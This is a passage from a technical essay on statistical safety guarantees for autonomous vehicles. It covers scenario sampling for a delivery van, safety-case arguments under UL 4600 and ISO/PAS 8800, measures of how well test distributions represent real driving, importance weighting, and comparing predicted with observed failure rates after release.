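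The "robust" controller in these simulations was a scenario design, computed from 30 points sampled from an 18-dimensional ellipsoid. Even 30 fresh test points without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that a controller fails on less than 9.5% of the ellipsoid. The experiment therefore compares an average over samples with a maximum over samples, and provides little evidence about a true worst-case design. The theory also assumes that some choice of A and B matches the real system exactly. Most importantly, it concerns average cost. An engineer can use domain randomization to design a good controller for a fixed but unknown value, but still has to test the controller against every plausible value to get a guarantee that holds for the fixed one.

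### An assignment for a delivery van

Consider a driverless delivery van with six uncertain conditions.

| Condition | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wind gusts | Random | Weather records exist, and gusts vary from trip to trip |
| Payload | Weigh it and bound the error | The depot can measure it before departure |
| Sensor ageing | Bound, up to the replacement limit | A van keeps the same worn sensor for months |
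| Road friction | Random weather, with bounded friction for each type of weather | Weather records are much better than friction records |
| Pedestrian | Random, with a separate test of deliberate obstruction | Most people behave much as they do in recordings, but some will exploit the van |
| Hostile driver | Bound | The driver can respond to the van and the weather |

Friction varies from trip to trip, but few companies know its distribution, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The engineer can sample the weather from records and then allow any friction within a range for that weather, perhaps 0.4 to 0.7 in rain. The set Θ then depends on δ, and Gugat's formulas cover this case. Low friction may coincide with other difficult conditions, so it belongs inside a joint guarantee.

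A worst-case bound on every pedestrian would make the van hardly usable in a city, because it would have to slow down for everyone on the pavement. Someone one metre from the van's path who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s reaches it in 0.67 seconds. If the van takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it was driving at 11 km/h or less. The engineer can instead sample ordinary pedestrians from a fitted behaviour model, and update the model after the launch in case people change their habits.

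Payload error and sensor ageing do not respond to the weather, so a fixed-value guarantee is enough for them. For trips without a hostile driver, the full requirement is then

P{δ : some permitted friction makes the van fail} ≤ ε, for every payload error and sensor age,

where δ contains the wind, the weather and the pedestrians. With 11 values each for payload error and sensor age, there are 121 combinations. At ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, each needs 1,852 scenarios, or about 224,000 in total, with a search for the worst friction in each one. If the engineer can show that the largest payload error and the oldest sensor are always the worst, 1,375 scenarios are enough. That may not be true, since a heavier van takes longer to stop but is steadier in a crosswind.

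The hostile driver needs a separate test, because including one in every scenario would give the failure rate for a city where every trip involves one. The engineer also has to limit what the driver can do. Suppose the van follows another vehicle at 50 km/h, reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s². A gap of 12.3 metres prevents a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes at 9 m/s² without warning. But no controller can guarantee that gap if a driver cuts in two metres ahead and brakes immediately. The engineer has to leave that manoeuvre out of Θ and list it among the risks the guarantee does not cover.

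## How safety cases argue that a test distribution is representative

A company that quotes a failure rate for the delivery van has to explain in the van's safety case why the simulated weather and pedestrians resemble those the van will encounter. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes a safety case as an explanation of how and why an autonomous vehicle is safe. A safety case is usually a written argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

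If the main claim is that the van fails on at most 1% of trips in service, the company has to show that V_P is low in the simulator, that the simulator predicts real failures, and that P is close enough to Q. Failure-free scenarios support only the claim about V_P. *Providing Evidence for the Validity of the Virtual Verification of Automated Driving* (2024) points out that applying simulator results to the road requires a separate argument that the virtual tests are valid. The claim that P is close enough to Q also needs evidence from outside the test, because every test scenario comes from P.

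Doubts about these claims add up. If an assessor is 90% sure that P is close enough to Q, the argument supports the main claim with at most about 90% confidence, however small β is. Raising β from 10⁻⁶ to 1% would lower that limit to 89% but cut the number of failure-free scenarios required from 1,375 to 459. The company could use what it saves to record real trips.

### What the standards ask for

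UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products from UL, an American safety organisation. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it sets out topics that a safety case must address, including testing, validation of the autonomy, data integrity and metrics. Each requirement comes with prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL requires a few items, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable way of compiling that log. It also warns that meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case and that the prompts are not exhaustive. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

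ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It lists representativeness among the properties that data should have, and defines it to mean that "the distribution of data corresponds to the information in the environment" and is free of biases. According to a draft from August 2024, the document does not set detailed requirements because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. It instead offers principles for an assurance argument that each project writes for itself. The draft's annexes include "assurance claim points", where a team adds separate support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The test result depends on the assumption that P matches Q, so a claim point is a good place to support that assumption.

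Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for well-defined coverage of the operational domain but doesn't define boundaries such as the one between light and heavy rain. It leaves these to more specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement.

Regulators sometimes use "representative" in a different sense from ISO's. In the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for explaining the UN rules on automated driving, test participants are representative if they include the range of skills and behaviours reasonably expected among users, and are not all engineers. For other road users, the proposal asks for a sufficiently broad range relevant to the ODD. A fixed set of test scenarios with one for each kind of pedestrian could meet that description, but it would not give a failure rate because it does not reflect how common each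 kind is. A safety case should therefore state which meaning of "representative" it uses.

The Commission also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. For instance, if one user in ten has poor hearing, a group of 29 randomly chosen participants has a 95% chance of including at least one person with poor hearing.

### The argument step by step

Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) quotes data scientist Feng Guo, who considers the choice of scenarios a key question in testing. A team that has built P from a taxonomy and traffic records can expect challenges to each step.

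| Step | Usual challenge | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tested trips are not the trips the company will sell | A map, hours, seasons and software version, with a count of real trips that fall outside them |
| Factors | Something important is missing | A hazard analysis, and trial runs that vary the omitted factors |
| Frequencies | The records come from convenient places and times | A sampling plan, or weights that correct for uneven recording |
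| Dependencies | Difficult conditions coincide more often than P allows | Counts of combinations, especially those linked to hazards |
| Sampling procedure | The team adjusted P or picked scenarios after seeing results | P, code and random seed fixed in advance, and a log of every run |
| Check against field data | The data used to build P also confirm it | Records kept back from the fitting |
| Monitoring after release | Conditions have changed since the test | Trip and failure counts for each cell, with limits that trigger a review |

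The hazard analysis that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used to choose factors for their parking system can also serve as evidence, because an assessor can trace each factor back to a hazard. However, the analysis can't include a cause that nobody thought of. A team can test omitted factors that the simulator can represent by varying them at random over a few hundred scenarios and checking whether failures become more common.

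A team can also use field records to estimate how likely it is to meet a condition missing from its list. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next record is of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of records. If 1,000 logged trips include four kinds of event that each happened once, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about 0.4%. The estimate depends on how finely the team distinguishes between kinds of event, and on whether future trips resemble the logged ones.

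A team can answer doubts about frequencies by planning the recording before it starts. The German research project *Concept for Statistically Representative Traffic Observations* adapted a method for surveys of moving traffic into a sampling plan for data used to assess automated driving. Without a plan, a company that records wherever its engineers happen to drive cannot tell how likely it was to miss a village road on a Sunday. The number of trips can also overstate how much the data shows. Ten thousand trips on one day share that day's weather, so they are closer to one observation than to ten thousand when estimating how often it rains.

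When Christensen and colleagues merge repeated flight states to build an ODD, they keep the visit counts as evidence of coverage. Those counts could also provide a first estimate of how often each state occurs.

The sampling procedure matters because a team can rerun a test until the controller passes. A controller that fails on 1% of scenarios has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. If the team runs ten such tests with different random seeds and reports only the best, the chance of a clean result rises to about 40%. Publishing the seed afterwards doesn't rule this out, since the team could have chosen a seed that gave a clean result. An assessor needs evidence that the team committed to both the seed and the distribution P before the first run.

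### Measuring how well P matches the records

A common way to check P against field data is to calculate a distance between two distributions. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Langner and colleagues (2023) define the representativeness of open-road tests as a statistical distance between the test data and reference statistics for the target operational design domain (ODD).

Whether recorded drives appear representative depends on the reference data they are compared with. Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein (2022), in *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, proposed comparing recorded weather and road conditions with several data sources. Hiller (2024), in *Representativeness Analysis of Driving Data*, developed the method using maps from OpenStreetMap and records from the German weather service. Software adds the road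 type and weather to each recorded drive, then compares how often each value or combination of values occurs in the drives and in the reference. The reference can weight roads by length, traffic or accidents.

These weightings can differ widely. Suppose motorways make up 2% of a region's road length, carry 30% of its traffic and have 10% of its accidents. A data set with 30% motorway driving matches the traffic, but its motorway share is 15 times that of road length and three times that of accidents. Traffic is the right reference for a failure rate per kilometre driven. Weighting by accidents may suit a team that wants to concentrate on dangerous roads, but those are the roads where human drivers crash, and an automated car may have trouble elsewhere.

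Hiller also calculates how many extra kilometres a team must record to balance its data. If 500 of 10,000 recorded kilometres are in rain and the reference share is 10%, the team needs another 556 rainy kilometres. It could collect them all in one wet weekend on one road, which would correct the share but add little variety.

Another approach is to use a statistical test, as Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019) do in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking* to check whether a set of scenarios can stand in for the real world when checking given requirements. It is sensible to make the answer depend on the requirements, since the same scenarios could be adequate for testing brakes but useless for testing lane detection. However, a test may find no difference only because it has too few data. If P assigns 3.1% of trips to rainy nights and the true share is 4.8%, a conventional test at the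 5% level would usually miss the error with 200 independent trips, but would catch it about 97% of the time with 2,000. A team that collects less data is therefore more likely to pass. Using an upper confidence limit on the distance between P and the true distribution avoids rewarding the team for collecting less data.

### A distance calculated from the suite's own counts

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an interval instead of a single distance, because nobody knows the true frequencies in the TOD. They describe the frequencies of their 32 cells with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. As in the earlier fog example, the analyst supplies a prior belief, made up of an expected share yᵢ for each cell and a strength n₀. After kᵢ observations in each cell, the distribution becomes Dirichlet(n₀y + k), with mean θᵢ. If the suite has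 shares πᵢ, the total variation distance is

D = ½ Σ |πᵢ − θᵢ|.

Calculating D for the lowest and highest plausible n₀ gives the interval, which is useful when data are scarce. With 40 recorded trips and n₀ between 5 and 20, the prior belief determines 11% to 33% of the estimate, so a wide interval would show that the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

The paper's example is a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately favours difficult conditions, such as adverse weather, which has 1.4 times its usual weight relative to clear weather. For n₀ of 5, 10 and 20, the published distances are 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045, and the paper concludes that the suite is highly representative. A distance of 0.0045 would mean that any condition's share of the suite is within half a percentage point of its share of expected operation. But by the paper's own probabilities, adverse weather makes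 up 30% of expected operation and 38% of the suite.

The explanation lies in the counts. The paper defines k as the number of suite scenarios in each cell, then uses the same symbol and the same total of 1,600 to update its estimate of the TOD. It contains no separate field counts. When the suite's own counts update the estimate, the formula for D reduces to

D = n₀/(n₀ + 1600) × D₀,

where D₀ is the distance between the suite and the prior belief. The published figures fit this almost exactly.

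| n₀ | n₀/(n₀ + 1600) | Published D | Implied D₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00312 | 0.00114 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00621 | 0.00227 | 0.365 |
| 20 | 0.01235 | 0.00452 | 0.366 |

With n₀ at most 20, D cannot exceed 20/1620, or about 0.012, whatever the suite contains. A suite of 1,600 scenarios of fast highway driving on clear days in light traffic would give a D of at most 0.011. Enlarging the suite would lower D further without making the suite more realistic. The example illustrates the calculation but cannot show whether the suite matches real operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the dependence between the two distributions as future work, noting that both often come from the same limited data and can share its biases.

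If separate field records agreed with the prior belief, the paper's stated weights would give the suite a distance of about 0.106 for every n₀. The published figures imply 0.366, so they seem to be based on a different suite from the one described in the text. The paper also prints the distance for n₀ = 15 as 0.0031 instead of the correct 0.0034.

The distance of 0.106 should be compared with the distance expected by chance. If 1,600 scenarios were drawn at random from exactly the right distribution over these 32 cells, their average distance from it would be about 0.05. The measured distance also depends on the choice of cells. Merging cells can make a mismatch look smaller. Comparing the suite with the prior belief by weather alone gives 0.082, and by time of day alone 0.052. Very fine cells can make the distance large even when the scenarios come from the right distribution. With 59,049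 equally likely cells, 1,600 random scenarios would be at a distance of about 0.97 from the distribution that produced them. A safety case should therefore report the cells and the distance expected by chance along with the measured distance.

### Oversampling with recorded weights

Favouring difficult conditions is often the right way to find faults, but it makes the test suite less representative of real use. If a team records the probability with which it drew each scenario, it can still estimate performance in real use by weighting each result by the ratio of the scenario's density in real use to its density in the test distribution.

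In the 32-cell example, slow urban driving at night, in bad weather and heavy traffic, makes up 1.7% of expected operation but 3.2% of the suite. The suite contains about 51 such scenarios instead of the 27 that would match their share of operation, so each has a weight of 0.54. Fast highway driving on clear days in light traffic makes up 13.3% of operation but 8.9% of the suite, so each of those scenarios has a weight of 1.50.

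Suppose the controller fails on eight of the 1,600 scenarios, a raw failure rate of 0.5%. The estimated rate in service is 0.27% if all eight are slow urban scenarios and 0.75% if all eight are fast highway ones. Without the weights, both cases would be reported as 0.5%. If later traffic counts show that the urban cell makes up 3% of operation, the team can change its weight to 0.95, adjust the others and recalculate without running new tests.

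Oversampling difficult scenarios raises the bound on V_Q only modestly here. With no failures in 1,600 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, V_P is at most 0.86%. The largest weight is 1.50, so V_Q is at most 1.29%, compared with 0.86% if every scenario had come from Q. The total variation bound would instead add 10.6 percentage points to the bound on V_P, which is a good reason to publish the largest weight alongside the distance. These limits assume that the scenarios inside each cell follow the distribution in use.

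The team can compute weights only if it knows the probability of drawing each scenario. It usually doesn't know this for scenarios that an engineer picked by hand or a search program found. *Virtual Test Scenarios for ADAS*, a paper on driver-assistance systems, reports that search programs also tend to produce situations so extreme that the system cannot avoid a fatal accident. The paper proposes measuring each scenario's distance from real drives to keep the search realistic. That makes the scenarios more plausible but does not give them probabilities, so a safety case should list the faults they reveal separately from any failure rate.

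A realistic set of crashes also differs from a realistic set of trips. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program whose crash scenarios match real crash statistics more closely than those from the methods it was compared with. Such scenarios are useful for testing whether a car can avoid the crashes people have. To turn the results into crashes per mile, a team would also need to know how often the car meets the situations that lead to those crashes. Scenarios modelled on human crashes may also include few situations that people handle easily but software does not.

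### Comparing predicted and observed rates

The strongest check on P comes after release, when the company can compare its prediction with what happens. Let pᵢ and Vᵢ be the predicted share of trips and failure rate in cell i, and qᵢ and Rᵢ the observed ones. Then

observed rate − predicted rate = Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)Vᵢ + Σqᵢ(Rᵢ − Vᵢ).

The sum with (qᵢ − pᵢ) is the error from wrong frequencies. The sum with (Rᵢ − Vᵢ) is the error from wrong failure rates within cells, which can come from the simulator or from a poor choice of conditions inside a cell.

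For example, suppose the taxi company that treated rain and darkness as independent predicts a failure rate of 0.62% but observes 0.96%. If its records show that rainy nights make up 4.8% of trips instead of 3.1%, and one in five of those trips still fails, the error in frequency explains the whole difference. If rainy nights make up 3.1% of trips as predicted but 31% of those trips fail, the frequency is already correct, and the company should examine the simulated rain.

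When failures are rare enough to be acceptable, confirming a predicted failure rate takes a lot of testing. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated a crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic instead of a list of set scenarios. In about 6,000 test episodes, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles. That is over 2,000 times the human rate the paper cites, which is 1.86 crashes per million miles. The test gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so it did not measure perception errors. The estimate also depends on whether the simulated traffic is as dangerous as real traffic. Developers could check this by running a realistic human driver model in the same simulation, but at the human rate they would see only about one crash every 540,000 miles.

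*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a comparison of this kind, in which testing or deployment shows whether a vehicle meets the metrics on which Waymo based its approval. Waymo's figures for driving up to June 2026 instead compare its crashes with those of average human drivers. That comparison is valuable to the public, but it would not show whether a prediction made before launch was right. A car could crash much less often than human drivers and still crash three times as often as its developer expected, which would mean that something in the safety case was wrong.

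According to the recall report that Waymo filed in 2025 over school buses, its cars began to misjudge some stopped buses after a software update. Test results from before the update therefore could not support a claim about the cars on the road after it. For this reason, monitoring should record the software version for every encounter with a stopped bus.

A company also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a review. If it expects ten failures a day and they are independent, 25 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 20,000. But failures can cluster on wet nights, so the company should set limits for individual cells as well.

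Monitoring can also take place inside the vehicle. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance note that an earlier safety case for their parking system had no quantitative argument for confidence in its claims. They add a model that updates a confidence score for the obstacle detector based on current conditions, such as light and rain. A car could use such a score to slow down in conditions where it has little test evidence.

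### A model statement

A guarantee is easier to check when it specifies the distribution as precisely as the failure rate. A complete statement for a fictional taxi company might read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In simulation, software version 7.3 breaks the requirement on at most 1% of trips drawn from P, with confidence 1−10⁻⁶ |
| Requirement | No contact with another road user, and no passing of a stopped school bus |
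| Distribution P | Estimated trip frequencies for the city, except that rainy nights receive 9.6% of draws instead of 4.8% |
| Variables | 32 cells for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. Within each cell, rainfall, gaps between vehicles and pedestrian behaviour follow fitted models, and P is uniform in friction for lack of measurements |
| Support | Rain up to 10 mm/h, friction from 0.3 to 0.9, no snow. P gives all other conditions zero probability |
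| Data source | 40,000 trips by the company's human-driven taxis from March 2025 to February 2026, with 10,000 of them kept back for checking |
| Test | 1,375 independent scenarios without a failure. The company fixed P and the random seed beforehand and filed the weights with the results |
| Match with use | No cell is more than 1.3 times as common in the kept-back trips as in P, and at most 0.4% of trips fall outside the support. Both are 95% limits that treat days, not trips, as independent |
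| Limit in service | At most 1.7% of trips, with about 90% confidence, if the simulator predicts failures correctly and P is right within each cell |
| Known gaps | Hostile drivers, changes in how people behave around driverless cars, roads opened since February 2026, and the effect of real rain on the cameras |

The limit in service is higher than the limit from the test because it allows for the mismatch in frequencies (1.3 × 1%) and counts every trip outside the support as a failure (0.4%). Its confidence is lower because it depends on two limits that each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

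Others can also reuse such a statement. Suppose an operator in a wetter city knows that 15% of its trips are on rainy nights and that conditions are otherwise similar. Dividing 15% by the 9.6% in P gives a density ratio of 1.56, so the same tests bound the failure rate there at about 1.6%, before any allowance for trips outside the support of P. If the company had given rainy nights only their usual 4.8% of the draws, the bound would be 3.1%.
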